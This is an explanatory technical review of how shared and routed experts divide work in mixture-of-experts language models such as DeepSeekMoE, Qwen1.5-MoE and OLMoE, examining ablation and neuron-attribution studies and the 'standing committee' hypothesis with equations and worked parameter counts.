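# Shared and routed experts in mixture-of-experts models: do they divide general from specialised computation?

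## How shared and routed experts work, and what is disputed about them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only some of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process each token (a word or a fragment of a word). It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a learned component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of its parameters on every token. Developers like the MoE design because it lets them add parameters without adding computation at the same rate. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and uses only 13 billion parameters on a token, yet equals or beats the dense Llama 2 70B on a range of benchmarks.

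*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, changed the mixture-of-experts design by running a few experts on every token instead of having the router select them. These are the shared experts, and the ones the router still selects from are the routed experts. The researchers hoped that shared experts would learn the knowledge that all text needs, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger successor, still uses this design, with one shared and 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, according to the configuration in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

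Researchers disagree about whether trained models divide their work in this way. The answer matters in practice. If the routed experts held subject knowledge, a developer could remove a dangerous subject by removing experts. If general abilities such as planning were in the shared experts, anyone looking for goals inside a model could start there.

### One transformer layer

Nearly all current language models, including MoE models, are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the vector the residual stream.

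A layer does two things in turn. Attention comes first, and lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens. After it comes the feed-forward network, which treats each token by itself: it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (the hidden units), applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Write $h_t$ for the vector of token $t$ as it enters the layer, $u_t$ for the vector after attention, and $h'_t$ for the vector that leaves. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer is

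$$u_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_T)_t, \qquad h'_t = u_t + \mathrm{FFN}(u_t).$$

All components of a transformer add their outputs to one sum, so a later component can use the output of any earlier one. This dependence matters for any claim that a skill is located in one part of the model.

MoE designs usually change the feed-forward network rather than attention. Feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A survey by Cai and colleagues reports that they account for about 90% of the parameters in PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. They also seem suited to being only partly active. The survey cites earlier work in which most inputs activated only a small share of the hidden units, and an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which about 20% of the experts were active in feed-forward layers, compared with 80% in attention layers.

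### Experts, router and gate values

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ experts, each of them a feed-forward network in its own right. The router holds one vector $e_i$ for each expert, as long as the residual stream. For each token it works through the same steps:

1. It multiplies the token's vector $u_t$ with each $e_i$ to get a raw score for each expert.
2. It turns the raw scores into positive numbers $s_{i,t}$ that sum to one (the softmax function).
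3. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The layer runs the chosen experts, multiplies each one's output by its gate value $g_{i,t}$, and adds the results to the residual stream.

In the notation of Dai and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$h'_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t), \qquad g_{i,t} = \begin{cases} s_{i,t} & \text{if } s_{i,t} \text{ is among the top } K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

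The choice happens afresh for every token and in every MoE layer, so two words of one sentence can go through quite different experts.

The router responds to the direction of a vector, so a subject can influence routing only by influencing that direction. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues from this that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which changes from early layers to late ones, and need not reflect expertise in a domain. The word "expert" can therefore mislead. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts* that nobody labels one module in advance as the expert for code and another as the expert for reasoning. Any roles the experts have develop during training.

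There are two conventions for gate values. In the equation above, the gates are raw softmax scores, and the chosen ones sum to less than one because the unchosen experts also receive part of the total. If the router scored 64 experts equally, each score would be 1/64, and six chosen experts would have a combined weight of only about 0.09. Many models therefore rescale the chosen gates to sum to one. ElKady and colleagues explain that without rescaling, the layer's output shrinks merely because the router spread its scores widely. The choice of convention affects how shared and routed experts compare, since a shared expert has no gate.

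### Load balancing

Without a mechanism to balance load, a router tends to collapse onto a few experts. Experts that happen to do well early in training receive more tokens, improve faster, and then receive still more tokens, while the others get hardly any training. A model with 128 experts may end up using only a handful. Imbalance can also slow computation, because developers usually spread experts over many processors, and one overloaded expert can delay a whole layer.

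The usual remedy is an extra penalty in the training objective. In the form that Cai and colleagues give for routers that pick one expert, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i P_i,$$

where $D_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average score the router gives that expert. When all experts receive equal shares, the penalty equals 1. When one expert receives every token with full confidence, it equals $N$. Training cannot adjust the count $D_i$ directly, because picking the top experts is an all-or-nothing step, so the pressure works through $P_i$: the more tokens an expert already gets, the harder the penalty pushes its scores down.

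Balancing sends some tokens to experts that suit them less well, and too strong a penalty evens out the router's preferences until the experts no longer specialise. Cai and colleagues also report a concern from the designers of Mod-Squad, another MoE architecture, that balancing may force one expert to serve conflicting tasks. DeepSeek's researchers multiplied their penalty by 0.01 in a model of 2 billion parameters but by only 0.001 in one of 16 billion, because at the larger size a stronger penalty made the model worse and brought no gain in speed. Such a weak penalty prevents collapse, but it may well allow some routed experts to stay much busier than others.

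### What DeepSeekMoE changed

Dai and colleagues saw two faults in earlier designs and made one change to address each. With only 8 or 16 experts in a layer, each expert receives very different kinds of tokens and must store unrelated knowledge in one set of parameters, which they call knowledge hybridity. Because processing any kind of token requires some common knowledge, several experts also learn the same things, which they call knowledge redundancy.

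DeepSeekMoE uses smaller experts to reduce hybridity, where one expert has to store many different kinds of knowledge. It splits each expert into $m$ smaller ones by dividing up its hidden units, and the router picks $m$ times as many, so the number of expert parameters and the amount of computation stay the same. The equations keep their form, with $mN$ in place of $N$ and $mK$ in place of $K$, but the number of possible combinations of experts grows. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 combinations to choose from. If each expert is split in four and the router picks 8 of 64, it has 4,426,165,368.

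Against redundancy they set aside $K_s$ experts as shared ones and reduced the router's picks by the same number. A complete DeepSeekMoE layer is then

$$h'_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{mN} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t),$$

where the router scores only experts $K_s+1$ to $mN$ and keeps the top $mK-K_s$. (The published equation starts the second sum at $K+1$. This is evidently a slip, since the line below it ranks the experts from $K_s+1$ onwards.) The first sum has no gates: shared experts enter with weight 1 on every token. The routed experts together carry a weight below 1. That alone does not make the shared experts more influential, because training can make a routed expert's output large enough to offset a small gate.

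The two changes work against each other slightly. With one shared expert, the router picks 7 of 63 experts instead of 8 of 64, which leaves 553,270,671 possible combinations, exactly an eighth of the earlier figure. The designers gave up some flexibility so that common knowledge could collect in an expert that is always active.

Load balancing applies only to the routed experts. DeepSeekMoE's penalty sums over the $mN-K_s$ routed experts and has to leave out the shared ones, since the router never scores them. This gives the designers' hypothesis some support, because a routed expert that was useful on every token would receive more tokens and raise the penalty, whereas a shared expert can process every token without adding to it. However, this is only an incentive, and it is weak when the penalty is weak.

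Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of the shared expert to Microsoft. In *DeepSpeed-MoE*, Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted the benefit of two experts per token without the extra traffic between processors that a second routed expert causes. In their Residual-MoE, every token passes through the same fixed network and one expert that the router chooses, and the layer adds the two outputs. On a small model (350 million parameters before they added 32 experts per MoE layer), validation loss was on a par with ordinary routing to two experts, and training ran more than 10% faster. Unlike DeepSeek, they thought of the routed expert as correcting the fixed network's errors, which does not require it to specialise in a subject.

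### Why the design does not settle the division of labour

The redundancy argument fits into a line of algebra. Suppose every token needs some function $c(u)$, and expert $i$ adds something of its own, $r_i(u)$. A layer without shared experts can supply both if every routed expert computes $c + r_i$. With gates that sum to one,

$$\sum_i g_i\,(c + r_i) = c + \sum_i g_i\, r_i.$$

The output is correct, but every routed expert stores its own copy of $c$. A shared expert needs to store $c$ only once, so the routed experts can use the freed capacity for the $r_i$.

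Conversely, any function can be moved out of the shared expert and copied into every routed expert without changing what the layer computes. (In DeepSeekMoE as published, the gates sum to less than one, so the copies would have to make up the difference.) Copying wastes limited capacity, which is a reason to expect training to put shared functions in the shared expert, but the equations don't guarantee that it will.

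*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. It assumes fixed routing, with each routed expert handling a given region of inputs, and compares how hard the learning problem is with and without a shared expert. A shared expert helps when it is better suited than the routed experts to learning the part common to all regions. Removing that part then leaves each routed expert a simpler target. If this condition fails, the gain is not guaranteed. The result also does not cover routers that learn at the same time as their experts, as real ones do.

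### A worked example: what always runs in DeepSeekMoE 16B

DeepSeekMoE 16B has 28 layers. The first uses an ordinary dense feed-forward network, because the designers found that the load across experts balanced especially slowly there. Each of the other 27 has 2 shared experts and 64 routed ones, and the router picks 6 of the routed experts for each token. The model has about 16.4 billion parameters and uses about 2.8 billion of them per token.

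*Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026), which uses the model as a test case, gives the sizes needed to calculate what fraction of the always-active parameters belongs to shared experts. The residual stream has 2,048 numbers, the vocabulary has 102,400 tokens, each expert has 1,408 hidden units, and the dense first layer has 10,944. If each expert consists of three matrices, as in DeepSeek-V3, it has 3 × 2,048 × 1,408, or about 8.65 million, parameters. If the model also keeps separate embedding tables for reading tokens in and for predicting them, the always-active parts have the following parameter counts.

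| Always-active part | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 28 layers | 470 million | 33% |
| Shared experts, 2 in each of 27 layers | 467 million | 33% |
| Embeddings, input and output | 419 million | 29% |
| Dense feed-forward network, first layer | 67 million | 5% |
| Routers, 27 layers | 3.5 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 1.43 billion | |

The six routed experts chosen in each layer add 1.40 billion parameters, bringing the active total to 2.83 billion. With all the experts included, the model has 16.38 billion parameters. Both totals match the published figures, which supports the assumptions, because a single table for both embeddings would give 2.6 billion active parameters, and two matrices per expert would give a total of about 11 billion for the whole model.

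Shared experts make up about a third of the parameters that always run, a sixth of those active on a given token, and under 3% of the whole model. The always-run total includes the input embeddings, although the model reads only one row of them per token. If both embedding tables are excluded, shared experts make up 46% of the total and attention 47%. On either count, attention is as large as the shared experts. So if the model needs something on every token, it does not follow that the shared experts hold it, because at least half of the parameters that always run are elsewhere.

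The configuration also determines how much text each kind of expert trains on. If the load is perfectly balanced, each routed expert trains on 6/64 of the tokens, or about 190 billion of the 2 trillion in this model's training run. Each shared expert trains on all of them, including law, code and poetry, so it sees more than ten times as many tokens as a routed expert of the same size. This is a good reason to suspect that shared experts will learn widely useful things.

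### Three senses of "general"

Calling a shared expert general can mean several things, the simplest being that it is used on every token. Shared experts are general in this sense by construction, and so are attention and the routers. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the design as having $S$ shared and $R$ routed experts, with an ordinary MoE model as the case $S=0$. The same passage also states that shared experts capture common features and routed experts learn specialised ones, which does not follow from the notation. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, makes the stronger claim that the division "ensures that shared experts capture common knowledge", but the division guarantees only that shared experts run on every token.

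An expert may also be *useful in every domain*, so that removing it would hurt the model on law, mathematics and code alike. Only experiments that test each domain separately can establish this. DeepSeek's own test comes close, but it switched off the shared expert and measured the damage on mixed text. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) looked at which experts matter most for each of a range of tasks, found shared experts over-represented among those that matter for many tasks, and describes them as "capacity hubs". An expert could be always active without being useful in every domain, for instance if it added almost nothing except on Python code.

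A routed expert could pass this test. When ElKady and colleagues recorded which experts a 48-layer multimodal model used on videos about 13 different topics, the sets overlapped almost completely from topic to topic in the first 28 layers (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical sets). This overlap shows only that the same experts ran, not how much each one contributed. Still, it suggests that routed experts are commonly used across many topics.

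In the most demanding sense of "general", an expert performs a *domain-independent function*, meaning it does the same job whatever the subject, such as tracking a negation or carrying a name forward. An expert can be useful in every subject without doing this. Each expert in DeepSeekMoE 16B has 1,408 hidden units, and some of them could store facts about statutes while others store facts about chemical reactions. Removing such an expert would hurt performance on both subjects, even though it performs no general function in either. A single unit can also respond to several unrelated concepts because models represent more features than they have dimensions, a finding that *RouterInterp* (2026) takes as its starting point. A domain-independent function may also be rarely needed. A routed expert that ran only on arithmetic would be equally useful for physics and bookkeeping but inactive on most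 tokens.

The architecture guarantees only the first sense. Someone hoping to find planning or goal pursuit in the shared experts needs the third, which is also the hardest to test because it requires an account of what an expert computes. Measuring how often an expert runs, or how much removing it harms the model's performance, does not provide that account.

### The three views

Dai and colleagues state the designers' view that shared experts take up the knowledge and processing common to all text, so that routed experts can specialise. Many surveys repeat this view. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) proposes that a general core forms among the routed experts, as a "standing committee" of a few that receive most of the router's weight in nearly every subject. A third view, which *RouterInterp* calls superposed specialisation, is that a single expert handles many unrelated fine-grained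 features, so neither "general" nor the name of a subject describes what it does.

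## The view that shared experts do the general work

Dai and colleagues argue that tokens sent to different experts need some common knowledge, and that without a shared expert to hold it, several routed experts each learn it. In their view, a shared expert removes this duplication, so the routed experts can specialise.

### How much duplication should we expect?

Different tokens almost certainly require some of the same knowledge. For example, a contract and a recipe both need verbs that agree with their subjects. But a model may not need a shared expert to keep this knowledge in one place. Attention also runs on every token and could hold some of it. So could a routed expert that the router picks very often, which is the idea behind the "standing committee".

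The expected duplication also depends on how many experts the router picks. The Switch Transformer, an earlier design, sends each token to a single expert, which has to supply everything the layer contributes, so every expert must contain whatever all tokens need. A router that picks 8 of 64 experts could send every token to the same general expert and use its other seven picks for the rest. Load balancing discourages this, but a weak penalty may not prevent it. So the redundancy argument is strongest against designs with one or two picks per token, and DeepSeek's own move to many small experts weakens it somewhat.

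The last step implies only that routed experts have free capacity. They might use it to divide the work by subject, by grammatical role, or in some way that has no simple name.

### The exposure argument

A separate argument is that shared experts train on far more tokens. If tokens are spread evenly across the routed experts, each routed expert in DeepSeekMoE 16B trains on only 9.4% as many tokens as a shared expert. When every token needs the same function, the shared expert gets far more feedback on it and should learn it well first. This leaves less error for the routed experts to correct, and so less pressure on them to learn the function themselves.

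Gate values probably do little to widen the training gap between shared and routed experts. The training signal that reaches a routed expert is multiplied by its gate, so a gate of 0.05 makes the signal from a token twenty times weaker than it would be at full weight. But DeepSeek trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, and this cancels most of any constant factor. Uneven load narrows the gap, because a routed expert that runs on half of all tokens processes half as much text as a shared one.

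A shared expert's exposure to every token is a reason to expect it to learn general functions, but not a reason to expect it to learn only those. It processes every legal text that a routed expert for law would process, so it has just as much data from which to learn law, and only its limited capacity would prevent it from doing so.

### What statistical theory adds

Learning one function from all the data has a cost if different tokens really need different functions. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, worked out this trade-off exactly for linear regression. They were interested in experts that a model reuses across layers, not in always-active ones, but the question has the same form: when is it better to fit one function for $M$ jobs than to fit $M$ functions? Let $V$ be the error that comes from limited data when each job has its own function,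 and let $B$ be the average squared distance between the jobs' true functions and their mean. Then

$$\text{error}_{\text{separate}} = V, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{pooled}} = B + \frac{V}{M},$$

and pooling wins if and only if $B < V(1 - 1/M)$. With ten jobs, a pooled function is better as long as $B$ is below $0.9V$. But $V$ is inversely proportional to the number of examples per job. As data accumulates the threshold falls, until even small differences between the jobs make pooling the worse choice.

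A shared expert works alongside the routed experts rather than replacing them, so partial pooling is a closer comparison. In partial pooling, each job uses a mixture, with weight $\lambda$ on the common fit and $1-\lambda$ on its own. The best weight is $\lambda^* = C/(B+C)$, where $C = V(1-1/M)$. This is close to 1 when data is scarce or the jobs are alike, and it falls towards 0 as data grows. If language models behave at all like this, the exposure advantage should matter most early in training and for rare patterns.

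Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *On DeepSeekMoE*, analysed DeepSeek's design directly. They assumed that the data come from a process that already has shared and routed components, each kind with half of the weight, and asked how fast a fitted model recovers them as the number of examples $n$ grows. Their summary is that shared experts need less data. This holds only in part:

- With feed-forward experts that use GELU, a common non-linear function, shared and routed experts have the same rates. If the fitted model uses several experts to imitate one true expert, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ for both kinds.
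- With linear experts, the shared ones can come out ahead. Where three fitted experts imitate one true routed expert, the part of its output that depends on the input improves as $n^{-1/6}$, against $n^{-1/4}$ for a shared expert. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data instead of 16.
- With the gates of DeepSeek-V3, which score each expert separately and then rescale, the order reverses in the case that the researchers consider realistic. Routed experts improve as $n^{-1/2}$, and shared ones still as $n^{-1/4}$.

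These results give no general reason to think that shared experts learn faster, because experts in real language models are non-linear. They also cannot show that a division of labour arises in training, because the assumed process contains one from the start. The result in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* cannot show this either, because it leaves out the joint training of experts and router. Evidence that a division develops has to come from trained models.

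### Swapping out the shared expert in a 2B model

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on a model with 2 billion parameters and nine layers. Each layer had one shared expert and 63 routed experts, of which the router picked seven. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens and measured its loss on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

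Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert and let the router pick an eighth routed expert in its place, which kept the amount of computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which is equivalent to going from a choice among about 6 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 11. This was worse than the loss of 2.060 for a dense model with a tenth of the parameters. They concluded that the shared expert holds fundamental knowledge that the routed experts lack, and that the routed experts cannot replace it.

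The shared expert is probably useful across many kinds of text. Severe damage to only a few subjects could also raise the average loss, but the rise is large enough to make this unlikely. If all of it came from a tenth of the text, the loss on that tenth would have to go up by about 6, to nearly 8, which is close to the loss of about 9 from guessing at random among the roughly 8,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

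But is the swap a fair one? The shared expert's output enters the layer with weight 1. The added expert enters with its gate value, which is the eighth-largest of the router's 63 scores. Those scores are positive and sum to one, so if $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest,

$$8\,s_{(8)} \le s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(8)} \le 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad s_{(8)} \le \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

The replacement expert's gate reaches 1/8 only if eight experts tie and the other 55 get zero weight. The swap therefore keeps the amount of computation constant but replaces an output at full weight with one at an eighth of that or less. This is inferred from the published equations, not measured.

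A larger output from the added expert could offset its small gate, but training would set the size of that output on tokens for which the expert ranked in the top seven, and in this test it ranked eighth. Another of DeepSeek's results suggests that low-ranked experts add little. With four routed experts running instead of seven, the model's loss was comparable to the 1.867 of GShard, an older MoE design from Google. Losing the experts ranked fifth to seventh therefore raised the loss by only about 0.06, a tenth of the increase from the swap. An eighth expert would presumably add even less.

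Dai and colleagues in effect deleted the shared expert, which can do great damage for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. The model had never run without its shared experts in training, and errors in early layers pass on to later ones. The shared expert might also add much the same vector to every token, an offset that later layers rely on. Removing this offset would badly damage the model even if the offset carried no knowledge. Researchers could test this by replacing the shared expert's output with its average over ordinary text. If most of the damage went away, the model needed the offset; otherwise, it needed something that varies from token to token.

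The result shows that this model depends heavily on its shared expert, probably for most kinds of text, but not that the expert performs the same function regardless of domain.

### Are the routed experts less redundant?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether routed experts duplicate one another. For each token, they blocked a share of DeepSeekMoE's routed experts, starting with those the router scored highest, and let the router choose from the rest. They did the same to GShard×1.5, a conventional model that uses two of its 16 experts for each token, with each expert 1.5 times the size of a standard feed-forward network. With nothing blocked, both models had a loss of 1.808. Blocking experts hurt DeepSeekMoE more, which the researchers took as a sign that its routed experts are harder to replace and that the conventional model's experts duplicate one another.

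Blocking an equal share of experts in each model is a reasonable comparison in one respect, because it removes similar fractions of the experts that each router would have selected. With an eighth of the experts blocked, for example, GShard×1.5 loses both of its selected experts and DeepSeekMoE loses all seven. But the comparison has a serious weakness as evidence for shared experts, because DeepSeekMoE differs from GShard×1.5 both in having a shared expert and in having much smaller routed experts. Smaller experts might be harder to replace whether or not a shared expert runs beside them. Testing a model with small experts and no shared one would have separated the two explanations.

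Gate values may also affect the result. Unless the router's scores are rescaled after experts are blocked, the substitutes get lower weights than the experts they replace. The size of the drop depends on the gap between each router's highest-scoring experts and the rest, which could differ between the two models. An expert might also be hard to replace because it is the only one that handles closing brackets, for example, rather than because it specialises in a subject.

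### Factual recall in Qwen1.5-MoE

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what shared and routed experts do in Qwen1.5-MoE, a 24-layer model from Alibaba. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and 60 routed experts, and the router picks four of the routed experts for each token. The shared expert is four times as wide as a routed one, so it supplies half the hidden units that run on each token.

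The researchers tested factual recall with short prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". They covered 12 relations, including capitals, official languages, birthplaces and the colours of fruit. Their main measure, HIT@10, is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They then ran the model with only some of its experts. The middle column below is derived from the experts' widths.

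| Experts running | Share of the usual hidden units | HIT@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top routed expert | 12.5% | 0 |
| Top two routed experts | 25% | 0 |
| Shared expert | 50% | 0.03 |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 62.5% | 0.04 |
| Shared expert and top routed expert | 62.5% | 0.82 |
| Shared expert and top two routed experts | 75% | 0.83 |
| Shared expert and top four (normal operation) | 100% | 0.85 |

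Li and colleagues call the pattern "basic-refinement". In their account, shared experts do basic work that every subject needs, such as recognising entities and parsing syntax, and routed experts refine the result with specialised knowledge, such as the link from Canada to Ottawa.

The clearest comparison in the table is between the two runs at 62.5%, which use the same amount of computation. Recall is 0.82 with the top-ranked expert and 0.04 with the second-ranked one, so the top-ranked expert evidently supplies something that the second does not. If the second-ranked expert kept its usual gate, it also had a smaller weight, which may account for part of the difference. The result is decent evidence that routed experts are not interchangeable, and it supports the part of the designers' view about specialised experts.

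The evidence about the shared expert is weaker. Running the top routed expert alone removes seven-eighths of the usual hidden units, so a score of zero is not surprising. The table has no run of all four routed experts without the shared expert, which would be the natural comparison with running the shared expert alone because both leave half of the units. A jump from almost nothing to nearly full recall also doesn't require a generalist and a specialist. Li and colleagues found a similar jump in OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has no shared experts. Its HIT@10 was between 0.15 and 0.19 with one expert running and 0.81 with three.

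### Does any test isolate entity recognition?

HIT@10 measures only whether the correct answer is among the model's top ten predictions, so none of these runs measures entity recognition. A model that recognises Canada as a country but cannot retrieve Ottawa gets the same score as a model that recognises nothing. Attributing recognition to the shared expert would require measuring it separately, for instance by training a simple classifier to predict "country" from the residual stream at the word "Canada". The classifier should succeed when only the shared expert runs and fail when the shared expert is removed.

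Li and colleagues are also inconsistent about where recognition happens. They assign it to shared experts in general, but in their detailed analysis of the Canada prompt, they credit routed expert 59 in layer 20 with recognising Canada as a geographic entity. Elsewhere they say an attention head in layer 18 identifies it as a country. All of these components might contribute. But if a routed expert and an attention head can both do "basic" work, the label "basic" does not distinguish the shared expert from the rest of the model.

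Wang and colleagues constructed a model that predicts correctly and whose router picks the expected expert each time, but whose output stays the same when they force a different expert. Correct answers and expected routing are therefore not enough to establish what an expert computes. To establish that, researchers have to change the expert while keeping everything before it fixed, and compare the result with the effect expected from its proposed role. The runs on Qwen1.5-MoE show that recall depends jointly on shared and routed experts, but they change experts throughout the model and have no separate prediction for entity recognition.

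### The neurons inside the shared expert

The same study contains a finding that counts against the general role, and it gets much less attention than the headline. Besides switching experts off, Li and colleagues scored individual hidden units, which they call neurons. Each neuron adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream $u$. Its importance for a correct answer $w$ is the increase in log probability when this vector is added:

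$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid u + g\,v) - \log p(w \mid u),$$

where $g$ is the gate value of the neuron's expert.

About 75% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons were in shared experts, as were 62% of the top 300. Shared experts supply half of the hidden units that run on a token, so their size alone would account for only about 50%. However, the score includes the gate, which lowers the scores of neurons in routed experts with small gates.

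The capital and language relations mostly depend on different neurons in the shared experts. Different prompts within one relation used many of the same neurons, but the overlap between the two relations was typically below 5%. If shared experts did the same basic work for every relation, the same neurons should matter for both. In an appendix, Li and colleagues themselves describe the role of shared experts as "task-specific". This looks like a wide expert that stores many separate pieces of knowledge, which makes it useful in every domain even though it doesn't perform a domain-independent function.

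I would not put too much weight on this finding, because the score measures only how far a neuron's own output pushes the model directly towards the answer. Neurons that write "Ottawa" will naturally differ from neurons that write "French". A neuron that detected Canada early on and passed this information to later layers could be essential and still get a low score. The researchers' figures are consistent with this concern. The first 13 layers, where they place the extraction of basic features, account for only 6.1% of the total score of the feed-forward layers. The method may therefore miss the general work it is supposed to locate.

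### Do shared experts protect against damage?

Li and colleagues also argue that shared experts act as a safeguard when routed experts fail. For each relation, they blocked the ten routed experts that contained the most high-scoring neurons and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and lower the further down it tends to be. On capitals, this lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 0.71 to 0.40, a fall of about 44%. Their abstract contrasts this with a 76% fall for OLMoE, which has no shared experts. In their table, however, OLMoE's score on capitals falls from 1.0 to 0.76, which is a fall of 24% rather than 76%, and smaller than Qwen1.5-MoE's on that relation.

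Over all 12 relations, however, the average published score fell by about 7% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 25% for OLMoE, as the safeguard idea would predict, but by only about 5% for Mixtral, which has no shared experts. Mixtral uses two of its eight large experts on each token, and Li and colleagues attribute its robustness to this denser use. Shared experts may well help a model survive damage, but this comparison can't show whether they do, because the three models also differ in depth, expert size and the number of experts used per token.

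### The follow-up on training checkpoints

Several of the same researchers later studied how such roles develop during training. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same neuron score to successive training checkpoints of OLMoE and of OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. They used 906 factual examples from the same 12 relations.

In OLMoE, a small group of neurons became important early and stayed important. At each stage, the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose importance grew most received on average 49% of all the gains, compared with 26% in the dense model. OLMoE's top 1% also changed less as training went on. By the end, the overlap between one saved copy and the next (neurons in both groups as a share of those in either) had risen to 44%, while in the dense model it had fallen to 5%. Switching off the top 1% reduced OLMoE's HIT@10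 by 35% and the dense model's by 96%.

OLMoE has no shared expert, so the follow-up cannot confirm any claim about what shared experts do. This core may still be the general component that the basic-refinement account describes. If so, it formed among the routed experts and attention heads, which would undercut the claim that common knowledge needs a dedicated component. It would not show that a shared expert is a bad place for that knowledge.

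The measurements also do not establish that the core is general. The researchers identified it only by its effect on factual recall and did not test whether the same neurons matter for other tasks, such as arithmetic or code. The two models differ in more than their experts. OLMoE has half as many layers as the other model, was trained on twice as many tokens, and had more code and mathematics in its training mixture. The researchers acknowledge this last difference as a possible confound.

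Part of the stability may come from the router. A neuron in a routed expert can matter only on tokens sent to that expert, so the set of important neurons can change less once the routing settles. Nguyen and colleagues trained small MoE models, with and without shared experts, and found that up to about 60% of routing decisions already matched the final ones after 5% of training. If OLMoE's router settled as quickly, a stable core of neurons could reflect early routing decisions as much as any general function.

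## The view that a general core forms among the routed experts

*The Illusion of Specialization* makes the most detailed case that a few routed experts do general work, even in a model that has shared experts meant to do it. It examines OLMoE, whose router picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer; Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128; and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which picks 6 of 64. Only DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has shared experts (two per layer), so it is the most direct test of the designers' claim that shared experts do the general work.

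### How the study picks a committee

The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and sorted the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. They ran each model on the questions, recorded the router's weights, and then did the following in every layer:

1. They averaged each expert's weight over all questions in a domain.
2. They ranked the experts within each domain, and gave every expert outside the top $k$ (the number the router picks) the rank $k+1$.
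3. They kept the experts that made the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains. With nine domains, this means at least eight.
4. From these they dropped any expert that another one beat on both its average rank and the steadiness of its rank across domains.

The remaining experts form the layer's standing committee. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite there are four of them, and together they take 70.5% of the routing mass. The other 60 routed experts share the remaining 29.5%. Per expert, the ratio is

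$$\frac{70.5\% / 4}{29.5\% / 60} \approx \frac{17.6\%}{0.49\%} \approx 35.8.$$

Committees have one to five members in all three models. The researchers measured agreement between two domains by taking the top $k$ experts for each and dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was about 0.87 in every model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two domains therefore typically share between five and six of their top six experts, whereas two random sets of six would share about 0.6 on average.

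### How much do the concentration figures add?

Most of the 35.8 ratio arises because the router picks only six experts, so the ratio is weaker evidence of a hierarchy among the experts than it looks. Suppose the same six experts ran on every question with equal weights. Any four of them would take 4/6, or 66.7%, of the routing mass, and each of the four would get 30 times the average share of the other 60 experts. The reported shares are often close to this baseline, though some are well above it.

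| Model and layer | Committee size / experts picked | Share if all picks had equal weight | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 3 / 6 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 / 6 | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 / 8 | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 / 8 | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 / 8 | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 3 / 8 | 37.5% | 50.9% |

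The same goes for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert gets everything. If $k$ of $E$ experts share all the weight equally, the coefficient is $1 - k/E$, which gives 0.88 for OLMoE, 0.91 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.94 for Qwen3. The researchers report 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. They suggest that a larger pool of experts makes a few more dominant, but the value for equal sharing rises in the same way, because 8 is a smaller fraction of 128 than of 64.

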